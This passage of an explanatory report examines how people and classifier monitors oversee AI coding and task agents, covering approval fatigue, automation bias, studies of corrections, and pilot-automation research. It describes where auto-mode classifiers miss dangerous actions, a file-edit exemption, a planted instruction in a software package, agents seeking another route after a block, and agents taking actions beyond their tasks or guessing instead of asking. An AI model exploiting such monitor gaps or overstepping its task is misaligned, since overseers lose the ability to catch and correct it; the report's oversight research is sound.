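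The developers tested the system on GAIA, a set of questions that each have one right answer but take several steps of research or calculation. One question requires looking up the ID number of an order of fungi in a botanical database, then calculating the check digit that number would have if it were an ISBN. A language model played the user, and no people took part in the test.

The Daily Pac (2025), a blog, reports that a system working alone answered 30.3 per cent of 162 questions correctly. It answered 42.6 per cent correctly with help from a simulated user that ran on a more capable model, and 51.9 per cent with help from one that had extra information about the task. The system asked for help on only 10 per cent of the questions, about once each, and the blog presents this as proof that a little human help at the right moment has a large effect.

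The figures don't quite support that. Going from 30.3 to 51.9 per cent means about 35 more right answers, but the system asked for help on only about 16 questions. According to the blog, the system also asked the user for the final answer on 18 per cent of the questions, or about 29. So a good part of the gain may have come from the user answering the question, which is closer to taking over than to correcting.

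The test does show that the agent could use information it lacked when somebody supplied it. It is unclear how often a real user would have that information, since someone who asks an agent for the check digit presumably doesn't know it. A simulated user with the right information also doesn't misread the plan, get tired, make harmful corrections or change its mind. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched people use the same system, several participants did change their minds, for instance by ordering extra dishes after seeing the menu.

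The tests took place in April and May 2025 with GPT-4o and o4-mini, so the scores are out of date. Even then, the best autonomous system in the developers' comparison scored 80 per cent on GAIA. That system answered a different set of questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that replacing the agent would have helped more than giving it a well-informed user.

Human help should stay useful longest when it supplies information that no agent can look up because it was never written down. *Atria Dawn* (2026) gives some idea of how common such help is. Its participants recalled the most serious difficulty in each task they had done with agents. They had got the work moving again themselves in 76 per cent of the 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty. The two most common forms of help, at 35 per cent each, were adding context or clarifying what was wanted, and diagnosing the problem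 or changing the method. Participants rarely edited part of the work (3.2 per cent) or took it over (0.7 per cent). These figures rest on memories of what got the work moving again, and they don't show whether the result was right.

Reviewers often have to volunteer this information, because agents don't reliably ask for it. *DeskCraft* (2026) tested agents in professional desktop software. Its analysis of work with a user covered two models, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6. Both did worst on tasks where they needed to ask the user about something the request left out, and they usually made a guess and stuck to it. The account agent did the same when it guessed that "test" in an address meant a test account.

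### Changing one action and replaying the run

None of these studies can measure the effect of a particular correction, because nobody knows how the same run would have ended without it. A simulation can run both versions. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a simulated online shop whose state they can restore exactly. They return to the moment before a chosen step, replace the agent's action with a different one, and let the same agent continue to the end. They do this five times, then five more times with the original action. The effect of the correction is the difference in success rate between the two sets of runs.

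The supervisors were language models, not people. Before each irreversible action (a refund, a cancellation, an email, a stock adjustment or the final report that the task is complete), the supervisor saw the run so far and the planned action. It could let the action go ahead or replace it with one other action, but it could make only one replacement per run and couldn't send the agent a message. It didn't know how the run would end. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

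The five supervisors stepped in on nearly all the failing runs and raised their success rate by 31 to 46 percentage points. They also interrupted between one and eight of the 25 sound runs, without lowering the success rate. In most of these cases, the supervisor issued a refund or sent an email in place of the agent's own, and the agent still finished the task.

In this test, one intervention before an irreversible action rescued many runs and broke almost none. The evidence that interventions rarely break runs is weaker than the evidence that they rescue them, because it rests on 17 interruptions in total and the researchers had chosen sound runs that succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time when replayed, which makes them hard to break. The supervisors could also change only one action, whereas people in the alarm errand could delete half the plan.

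The high share of failing runs matters too. If only one run in 20 were heading for failure, the supervisor that interrupted eight of the 25 sound runs would stop about six sound runs for every failing one. Each stop might do no harm, but it would take time.

In another part of the study, which includes a clearly harmful correction, the researchers gave 13 models the complete record of a failed run, told them it had failed, and let them change one action anywhere in it. In one case, a customer was owed compensation for late deliveries, and the only thing wrong was the email telling him about it. Nine models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five replays, compared with one in five with its own email.

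Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the refund just before the email from €2.66 to €12.26. The original amount was right, and the agent had no way to take money back from a customer, so it never succeeded in replays with the new refund. With the original refund, it succeeded in three of five replays, because it sometimes wrote a better email on another try. Gemini 3.8 Flash made this mistake despite being one of the two best live supervisors. It detected that something was wrong but changed the step before the faulty email.

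GPT-6.1 Sol was among the better models at repairing runs it knew had failed, with a gain of 45 points, but as a live supervisor it gained only 31 on the same runs. It tended to step in early, and in 81 per cent of its interventions it made the agent read a document or an order instead of fixing the action. The other supervisors did this less than half the time. Canale and Soulis suggest that an early hint leaves the later decision to the agent, which can then repeat the mistake. This is a reason for the engineer to correct the filter at step 5 rather than tell the agent at step 1 to reread the rules on deleting accounts.

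A narrow correction also requires less of the agent afterwards. In *DeskCraft*'s tests, both models did best when the user gave concrete guidance on what to revise, and worse when an interruption forced them to replan halfway through. Large changes are therefore more likely to go wrong, both in the person's edit and in the agent's response to it.

These results favour correction when the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't, the error is visible in what the reviewer sees, and the edit is small. Repairing step 5 meets all three conditions if the list of accounts is on the screen, because the engineer knows about the staff field, can see the bakery's name, and changes one filter. The currency plan needed an equally small edit, and its flaw was on the screen, but most people overlooked it. They had learned the rule about main steps only minutes before, and the agent's plan looked sensible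 unless they applied that rule.

An engineer who rewrites steps 3 to 7 because the plan seems clumsy meets none of the conditions for a useful correction. The engineer has no evidence that the plan is wrong, adds no facts, and could introduce a mistake in any of the five steps. The engineer would do better to say what seems wrong, let the agent propose a change, and compare it with the original.

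### Whether better agents make harmful corrections more likely

As agents improve, a reviewer who keeps the same habits has fewer errors to fix and more sound plans to damage. For the careful reviewer from the account job, about one in six edits is harmful if 7.7 per cent of plans are bad, and more than six in ten are harmful if only 1 per cent of plans are bad.

It is harder to say whether the reviewer would also spoil a larger fraction of the sound plans. A more capable agent may choose a method the reviewer hasn't seen before, and reviewers can easily mistake an unfamiliar step for a wrong one. On the other hand, people who rarely find an error may stop editing. The study by He and colleagues can't settle this because all its participants worked with the same weak agent, and none of the other studies compared people's corrections of weak and strong agents.

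A stronger agent might also cope better with a bad edit. It could finish the job despite a needless interruption, as the agents in the simulated shop did, or point out that the new filter matches the wrong accounts. But an agent that follows instructions more faithfully is also more likely to carry out a wrong one, such as the engineer's instruction to remove the step that checks for active subscriptions.

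The errors that a stronger agent still makes may also call for a retry rather than an edit. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, which passed 92 per cent of the late-delivery tasks at the first attempt. In 210 attempts, they found only three failures that recurred when the agent tried the task again, and even those runs succeeded 60 to 80 per cent of the time when replayed from partway through. A weaker agent had produced 21 recurring failures on 20 of the same tasks. Most of the stronger agent's errors were therefore slips it would probably avoid on another try.

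A reviewer who suspects a slip can reject the action and have the agent try again. This takes some time but doesn't add the reviewer's own mistakes to the plan. Retrying works less well when the agent lacks a fact, because the agent will probably make the same choice again. For example, an agent that hasn't been told about the staff field may well search for "test" every time.

The engineer can often find out which case it is before changing anything. If step 5 looks suspicious, the engineer can have the software count the selected accounts that have an active subscription. If the count is four, the filter needs fixing. If it is zero, the engineer has no reason to change today's list but still has to consider the next run.

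## Why reviewers stop looking after many approvals

Counting the accounts with an active subscription only helps if the engineer is still paying attention at step 7. Suppose that by the end of an afternoon, the engineer has approved sixty harmless commands from the same agent, pressing the same key each time. The next prompt's list includes a bakery, Greatest Loaf, but the engineer presses the key again without reading the list, and the agent deletes the bakery's account.

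Developers call this approval fatigue, but tiredness is only one possible cause, and rest wouldn't fix the others.

### Tiredness, rarity, habit and trust

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied lapses of attention because radar operators were missing signals late in their watches. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in equal steps and press a key whenever it took a double step. The test lasted two hours, and people missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour than during it.

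The decline in vigilance found in the clock test applies less well to approval prompts than to management by exception, where an objection can come too late. A double step of the clock is over in a moment, so a watcher whose attention lapses cannot go back to it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts such brief signals with medical images, which stay on the screen until the expert moves on. An approval prompt also stays until somebody answers it.

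Even a fresh observer often misses things that seldom appear. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures made of overlapping, see-through photographs, like luggage X-rays. Cutting the share of pictures that contained a tool from 50 per cent to 1 per cent raised the miss rate four-fold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect.

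It seems to get worse as targets become rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of the 30 that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. (Players had also had less practice with the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap.)

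These misses happen partly because people who almost never find a target get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too early. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that misses fell when people could correct their last answer.

Daydreaming is another reason reviewers stop looking. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10 per cent of the displays for some people and in half for the rest. After a quarter of the displays, the software asked whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare. The finding relies on self-reports, and dangerous commands are probably much rarer than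 one in ten.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something a person has met many times, and it can happen even when the person is wide awake. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier research in which people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate. A reviewer may have formed this habit by accepting cookie banners and software licences years before using an agent.

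Complacency has more to do with trust in the agent than with familiarity with the prompt, so an engineer who trusts the agent may skim a prompt even if its design is new to them. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, that practice alone doesn't remove it, and that it arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Developers face this competition when they answer prompts while writing other code.

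Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower kind of damage, the loss of skill, in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate the work they can and leave a person to step in when the machine fails. But that person loses practice at the work, and so is least prepared for the difficult cases that remain. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the same thing is now happening to people who oversee agents. An engineer who hasn't written a query for a year could read step 5 carefully and still not think of "Greatest".

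Of these causes, habituation fits approval prompts best. The prompts arrive dozens of times a session, look alike and should nearly always be approved. Because bad actions are rare, approving without reading almost never has a bad result that the reviewer can see, so the habit continues. The rare-target experiments are a closer match for spotting an error inside a long prompt, since finding one bakery among 212 accounts is much like finding a knife in a suitcase. Complacency probably matters most after a reviewer has worked with a good agent for months.

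None of these causes explains every miss. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants kept running tests and inspecting outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic published the largest experiment on this problem in August 2026, when it made auto mode, Claude Code's automatic checker, the default on several plans. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

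The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier, the language model that makes decisions in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
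| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. In the earlier account job example, a review is worthwhile only if its catch rate is above about 16 per cent, so a drop this large would make a barely worthwhile review not worth doing.

The low starting point matters more than the decline. Early in a session, before 50 prompts could have tired them, testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands. If their attention had never slipped, they would have caught about 17 per cent overall instead of 13.6. Fatigue within the session can't explain why they missed the other 83 per cent, but habits from other software or a poor understanding of the commands could.

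The study also can't show which mechanism caused the decline. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester has worked longer, seen the same box more often and watched the agent behave well more times. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to vary the pace of the prompts, their appearance and the share of bad ones.

The comparison between early and late prompts may also be flawed. A tester who approves everything instantly gets through 50 prompts sooner than one who reads them. If the vendor didn't choose the position of the dangerous command at random, the late group may contain more of these fast testers. Anthropic's post doesn't say how the vendor chose the position.

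The 13.6 per cent figure may also be too low for people working on their own projects. The testers didn't own the code, and a command that wipes a disk does no harm in an environment built for a study, so some may have recognised the danger and not cared. Stakes seem to affect how well people spot problems. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when targets carried unequal rewards than when they carried equal ones, although rarity still had a stronger effect than reward.

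Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands in these sessions. Without that number, 89 per cent is hard to judge, because a checker that blocked every command would score 100 per cent. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to support a change to its own product. And a command swapped in from outside has nothing to do with the work in progress, which should make it easier for both a person and a classifier to spot than an agent's own mistake.

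Even so, these objections cannot fully explain the gap. If people caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own code, they would still miss about six in ten. Willison accepted the conclusion about approval fatigue but pointed out that auto mode still let 11 per cent of the commands through. He also asked for more independent confirmation of its defences against planted instructions. As of December 2026, no independent team seems to have repeated the experiment with human reviewers.

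The closest independent comparison gave people an easier job. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through one day of emails, travel and purchases. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions belonged to the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that went beyond the tasks.

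That is more than four times the testers' rate. Bad actions were common, every prompt described the action in everyday words, and the study took about 11 minutes. The studies also measured different things, since a lounge pass is merely unrequested and some people may have wanted it. But the contrast suggests that the 13.6 per cent rate applies to one kind of prompt in one kind of session, and that reviewers can do much better under other conditions.

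### What people do on their own projects

Anthropic takes the 97 per cent approval rate for Claude Code's prompts as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The rate is weak evidence on its own, because even a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 99 per cent of proposals if 99 in 100 were harmless.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they clearly don't approve everything by reflex. A plan arrives before the work starts, when the user is still thinking about the task, while a prompt interrupts whatever they have moved on to. But the rejection rate doesn't show that users check plans for harm, because they may reject a plan when they dislike the design, want a smaller change, or have remembered another requirement.

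In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run certain shell commands (typed instructions that control a computer) without asking. Five per cent allowed any shell command. Another 43 per cent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

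A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Any catch rate measured on prompts leaves out the actions that ran without one.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little; some reports involved both. So in most of the 105 cases, the user had no prompt to overlook. These counts can't show how risky automatic approval is, because people don't file reports when it goes well.

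In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about their habits. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of the others. That difference could easily be chance, so developers who review code carefully don't seem to be any more careful when approving actions.

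Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make reviewers more careful either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more unreviewed approvals than others for six of the seven types of action. These results are self-reported, and the survey can't explain the pattern, but they give little reason to expect that training courses that only tell reviewers about the risks will work.

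Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the difference may reflect riskier work among people who approve by hand. The harm ratings also came from a language model.

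### What the classifier misses

Auto mode has spread since August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says it is now the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan. Review in this mode depends less on the person's attention, so the classifier's blind spots matter more.

Anthropic described an earlier version of the classifier in its engineering post of March 2026. A quick first pass, which errs towards blocking, flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. A slower second pass then rechecked the flagged actions. This cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent, because it cleared some of the dangerous actions that the first pass had caught. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere, the full process missed 5.7 per cent.

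In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but mistook something in the conversation for permission. For example, it treated "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as consent to overwrite the code's shared history.

The same mistake could happen in the account job, because the engineer did ask the agent to delete test accounts. The classifier sees the engineer's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic withholds the commands' results so that an attacker can't use them to plant instructions for the classifier. The classifier therefore never sees the list of accounts. It might block step 7 for being a mass deletion, but only the engineer could recognise the bakery's name.

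Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on tasks where the user's aim was clear but its limits were not. Auto mode let through 81 per cent of the actions that went too far. More than a third of actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because Claude Code lets agents edit files inside the project without a check. Among the 160 actions that reached it, the classifier missed 70.3 per cent of the bad ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81 per cent and Anthropic's 17 per cent to the different mix of tasks.

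Their test dates from April, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with help from outside attackers. But the exemption for files remained in the version that *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested later in the year. Willison pointed out another gap. A malicious software package could include an instruction for the agent to fetch some files before running its tests, and the program that fetched them could steal the user's data. He didn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent this.

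Anthropic still advises users to review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems, and step 7 is such a change. This advice helps only if the user reads the prompt, which most of the testers apparently didn't do. The problem is therefore how to save the engineer's attention for that one prompt.

### Fewer prompts, and a person for what remains

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for asking reviewers less often, because a reviewer can read five requests carefully but by the three-hundredth will approve a malicious action along with the rest. This is plausible, but Anthropic's figures suggest the gain would be modest. Suppose a session has 100 prompts, and reviewers catch 17 per cent of dangerous commands in the first half and 5 per cent in the second, for an average of 11 per cent. Cutting the session to ten prompts would raise that to 17 per cent at most, unless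 reviewers also changed how they read the requests.

In Yan's experiment, a language model approved eight of the 18 actions for some participants and showed them only the other ten, including all seven that went too far. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with about eight for those who saw all 18, although the model may have removed the prompts that were quickest to answer. They blocked 53.9 per cent of the actions that went too far, which was no better than the 59.6 per cent blocked by those who saw all 18. Seven of their ten prompts showed such actions, so rarity can't explain why they failed to block the rest.

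A third group in the same study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Such rules save attention only if people are willing to write "never", but this group chose "ask me" for 114 of its 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the bad actions they were asked about, and blocked only 97 of 245 bad actions overall.

Software can also use past approvals to learn when to stop asking, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against reading repeated approvals as a preference, since they may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. If an engineer has clicked "allow" sixty times without reading the requests, those clicks don't show whether they would want the next action to run.

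If a classifier screens every action, the company still has to decide what happens to the ones it flags. Handing them all to a person could be a mistake. In the table from Anthropic's study, the classifier flagged 937 dangerous commands, and the testers had approved 800 of them. People would presumably refuse more if the prompts came with a warning and mostly concerned dangerous actions. But Yan's participants still approved 46 per cent of the bad actions when these made up most of what they saw.

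Auto mode instead blocks the action and tells the agent why, so that it can look for a safer way. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code resumes asking the user. Blocking is practical because after a false alarm the agent usually only has to try again. Among 10,000 actions of which ten are dangerous, a classifier with the March error rates would block about eight dangerous actions and about 40 harmless ones. A person who had to judge all 48 would soon learn that most flags are false alarms.

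This approach has two weaknesses. First, an agent that looks for another way may find one that does the same damage without triggering the classifier, and the only safeguard against this is an instruction not to do it. Second, when Claude Code asks the user for help, the user may not have followed the work for an hour, which is another example of Bainbridge's irony. The request for help should therefore include what the agent was trying to do and what the classifier has already blocked.

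Having a person recheck everything the classifier allows would not help much either. In Anthropic's study, the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. Adding their review would have raised the combined catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, but would have required 1,053 people to answer prompts all session. A person adds more when they have evidence that the classifier lacks, such as the list of accounts at step 7.

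### Removing the need to ask

An isolated environment, or sandbox, limits what the agent can reach, so most of its actions need no approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes the one in Claude Code, which reduces the number of approval prompts by restricting the files and network connections available to shell commands. Willison prefers this approach because it doesn't depend on a human or a machine recognising a bad command.

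Anthropic notes that isolation requires configuring every new capability, and that anything needing access to the network or the host computer breaks it. In the account job, the agent could do steps 1 to 6 with permission only to read the customer database and write its own file, which would spare the engineer the first six prompts. Isolation wouldn't help with step 7, the first dangerous step, because it has to change the real database.

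Reviewing whole plans instead of single steps would also mean fewer prompts for reviewers. Users reject plans 13 times as often as single actions, so they are at least reacting to plans. Nobody seems to have measured whether they also catch more of the dangerous steps. Agents can still go wrong while carrying out a sound plan, so the deletion would need its own prompt.

### Breaks, rotation and warnings that change

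Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, moving reviewers between tasks, and splitting long watches among several people. They take these ideas from research on other kinds of work and didn't test them on people who oversee agents. Breaks suit Mackworth's problem best. If a break fully restored a reviewer in Anthropic's study, the catch rate would return from about 5 per cent to 17, which is still poor. Rotation brings in a fresh reviewer, who may not know about the staff-created field.

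Their proposal that reviewers regularly do the work without AI addresses Bainbridge's problem more directly. An engineer who writes a few queries by hand every month is more likely to see what is wrong with step 5. This practice takes working time, and it doesn't help if the engineer isn't reading the plan.

Changing how a warning looks can reduce habituation. In brain-imaging experiments published in 2015, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues found that people's visual response to a security warning dropped sharply on the second viewing, but dropped less when the warning's appearance kept changing. A stronger brain response doesn't guarantee a better decision, though. If every prompt has a new colour, the engineer may notice the box and still learn nothing about the accounts.

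It would be better to vary a prompt's appearance according to its content. Routine prompts could stay plain, while the prompt for step 7 could open with "212 customer records, 4 with an active subscription", which also gives the reviewer something to judge. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without a close look, though this may only be because careful people are more likely to read diffs.

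Laboratory experiments suggest that easy fixes may not stop people from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce these misses, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting bursts of trials with common targets and feedback on people's answers helped, and it also increased false alarms. For people reviewing an agent's actions, the equivalent would be short practice sessions with many known bad actions, similar to the seeded errors that can test a reviewer. A countdown that disables the approve button for five seconds is easier to build, but there is little reason to expect it to help much, since forcing people to slow down didn't work in that experiment.

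A delay after the decision may be more useful than one before it. Fleck and Mitroff's result suggests that some people realise their mistake just after making it. The gate could hold an approved deletion for ten seconds and show a cancel button. That would save the bakery if the engineer noticed its name just after approving, but not if the engineer had never looked at the list.

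## How a proposed plan sways the person who checks it

An engineer can read all 212 account names at step 7 and still approve the deletion. Suppose the engineer stops at Greatest Loaf, thinks it sounds like a real bakery, then decides the agent must have had a reason to list it. The engineer was paying attention, but gave the agent's proposal more weight than the name as evidence of whether this was a test account.

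Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's proposal instead of checking the evidence oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows the proposal despite available evidence against it, as the engineer does here. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, an engineer might never look for active subscriptions because the agent reported "no issues found."

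Either error can look like inattention, but the remedies differ. Fewer prompts may help a reviewer whose attention fades over many approvals, but they won't help one who has studied the plan and believes it. To tell these reviewers apart, a researcher has to know what they looked at and how they interpreted it.

### Thirty pilots and a storm forecast

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, recorded both. They asked 30 airline pilots to think aloud while rerouting flights around bad weather. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown commercially for an average of 9,300 hours. Each used one of three versions of a planning aid, ten pilots per version, and spent about half of the three-hour session learning it.

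All three versions showed a map with the current weather and a one-hour forecast, and compared up to four routes by fuel, time and distance. In the sketching version, the pilot built a route by clicking on navigation points one by one, and the computer calculated the altitudes, fuel and arrival time. In the constraints version, the pilot could also set the most turbulence and rain he would accept, and the computer found the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both tools and, as soon as the case began, displayed a route chosen to avoid all turbulence and rain. The experimenter told these pilots that they could accept that route, keep the original or develop their own.

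Every pilot worked through the same four cases. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group ended up with the computer's route or one in the same direction. The sketching pilots never saw the computer's choice, so their column shows how often people arrived at it unaided.

| Case | Computer's route | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | Reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
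| 2. Oakland to Joliet | Better than the alternative | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | Poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | Reasonable | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In the third case, thunderstorms were scattered ahead of the aircraft, some too tall to fly over. The computer planned as if the forecast were certain. The automatic version proposed an eastern route because it would avoid all rain and turbulence if the forecast held. But that route ran between two severe storms, which could have merged because summer storms in Texas are volatile. A western route was better, although it met some turbulence near the end.

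One of the ten pilots in the sketching group chose the eastern route, compared with three in the constraints group and four in the automatic group. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues say that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route. The difference is three pilots, and with groups of ten, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 30% of the time, so this result alone can't establish the effect.

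The pilots' spoken reasoning is better evidence, and it shows that the automatic group did not accept the proposal blindly. All ten looked at the radar, and nine worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the constraints group. Several produced the western route, saw moderate turbulence in its last third, and rejected it. With no other option in mind, they went back to the eastern route and showed no sign of considering what would happen if the storms beside it moved. One pilot who did this said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

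These pilots rejected the alternative for a single fault and then accepted the computer's proposal by default. The engineer could do the same at step 5. For example, the engineer might try the staff field instead of the search for "test", find that the new list includes a customer who signed up by phone, and go back to the agent's filter even though it catches four paying customers. Running the same subscription count on both lists would prevent this.

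Layton and colleagues object to the word "overreliance" for such results because designers can't tell from it what to change. They give a more specific cause for the first case, where everyone flew north around a line of storms. The sketching pilots had to choose each leg of the route. At one navigation point they zoomed in on the map and saw that the shorter leg passed close to the forecast storm. Some then wondered aloud whether the storm might move further north, and six of the ten chose a wider route. Of the 20 pilots who could use the computer's search, 18 viewed the finished route on the national map and concluded that it looked fine.

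Both routes were reasonable, so the case shows a difference in thinking rather than an error. The researchers had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots consider uncertainty less, but they didn't foresee this in the first case because they hadn't thought enough about the forecast there either.

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes how the team repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. Based on both groups, *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) concludes that a suggestion shown early in a person's work on a problem can change how they assess the situation as well as how they judge the alternatives. A changed assessment is the harder of the two to correct. If the list at step 7 has the heading "Idle test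 accounts", the engineer may start to see the bakery as a test account, and will then compare every possible filter against the wrong facts.

### When the automation does more than expected

Answering an approval prompt is closer to another pilot task, agreeing to what the flight computer is about to do with an instruction from the ground. In their experiment on management by consent, Olson and Sarter had each pilot fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control, called clearances. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the clearance included incompatible goals, and in others the automation was going to carry out the clearance inappropriately.

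Both kinds of conflict can occur in the account job. A request to "delete every idle account and keep every customer" has conflicting goals, because some customers are idle. The other kind occurs when the request is sound, such as deleting idle test accounts, but the agent implements it with a bad filter. Olson and Sarter (1999) note that earlier experiments had not examined this distinction, although their survey of pilots suggested that both kinds happen in practice. They also studied time pressure, graphic and text displays, and the effect of letting pilots load a clearance directly from a digital message into the flight computer.

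The pilots missed conflicts more often under time pressure, and they were particularly bad at catching conflicts in how the automation would carry out the clearance. They were most likely to miss those conflicts when the automation did more than they expected.

A reviewer's expectation works like a checklist, so extra actions are easy to miss. Suppose a pilot expects the aircraft to descend and then turn. Checking the display for those two actions would reveal a missing turn, but nothing would prompt the pilot to check whether the automation will also reduce speed.

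An agent's side effects are extra actions of this kind. At step 7, the engineer expects a number of accounts to be deleted and can confirm that they will be. That check still passes if the database also deletes the invoices attached to those accounts. Overeager agents cause the same problem. The gate could help by doing a dry run and separately listing any changes the request didn't mention, such as "Also deletes 1,340 invoices", which the engineer's own checklist would not include.

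*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), a thesis on the same problem, found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to missed conflicts. The second result is unexpected if pilots missed conflicts simply because they trusted the machine too much. Perhaps pilots who distrust the automation use it less and have only a vague idea of what it will do, though that is a guess. The effect of trust in controllers is easier to understand. Similarly, an engineer who receives the account job from a respected colleague may check the agent's work but never question the request.

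Pilots in the survey wanted consent because it gave them control. In the experiment, pilots had that control but still agreed to actions that conflicted with their instructions or with each other. A company therefore can't assume that an approval step catches errors just because its reviewers like it.

### The missing independent expectation

Olson attributes the missed conflicts to a combination of two failures. The pilots couldn't form expectations of what the automation would do, so they had nothing to guide their monitoring. The automation also gave poor feedback about its goals and actions, so a conflict didn't stand out to a pilot who wasn't looking for it. Either a clear expectation or a conspicuous display might have been enough for the pilots to notice the conflicts.

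A reviewer who reads the agent's plan first often bases their expectations on it. After reading "Keep only the test accounts", the engineer expects a list of test accounts and reads the next screen as one. Even an expectation formed before reading the plan may be too vague to help. In the first flight case, one pilot decided to go north, asked the computer for a route, and remarked, "That looks like about what I would have in mind." Almost any northern route would have matched that idea. The people who accepted flawed but plausible errand plans in He and colleagues' experiment may have had the same problem.

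A ready plan can also reduce the number of alternatives a person considers. In the first flight case, four of the ten sketching pilots worked out routes on both sides of the storm, and none of the other 20 did. In the third case, however, the automatic group explored the most. The proposal may therefore do less harm by keeping reviewers from looking at alternatives than by giving them something to fall back on whenever an alternative has a fault. If so, more searching doesn't help unless the reviewer also looks for faults in the proposal.

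### Drafting an answer first

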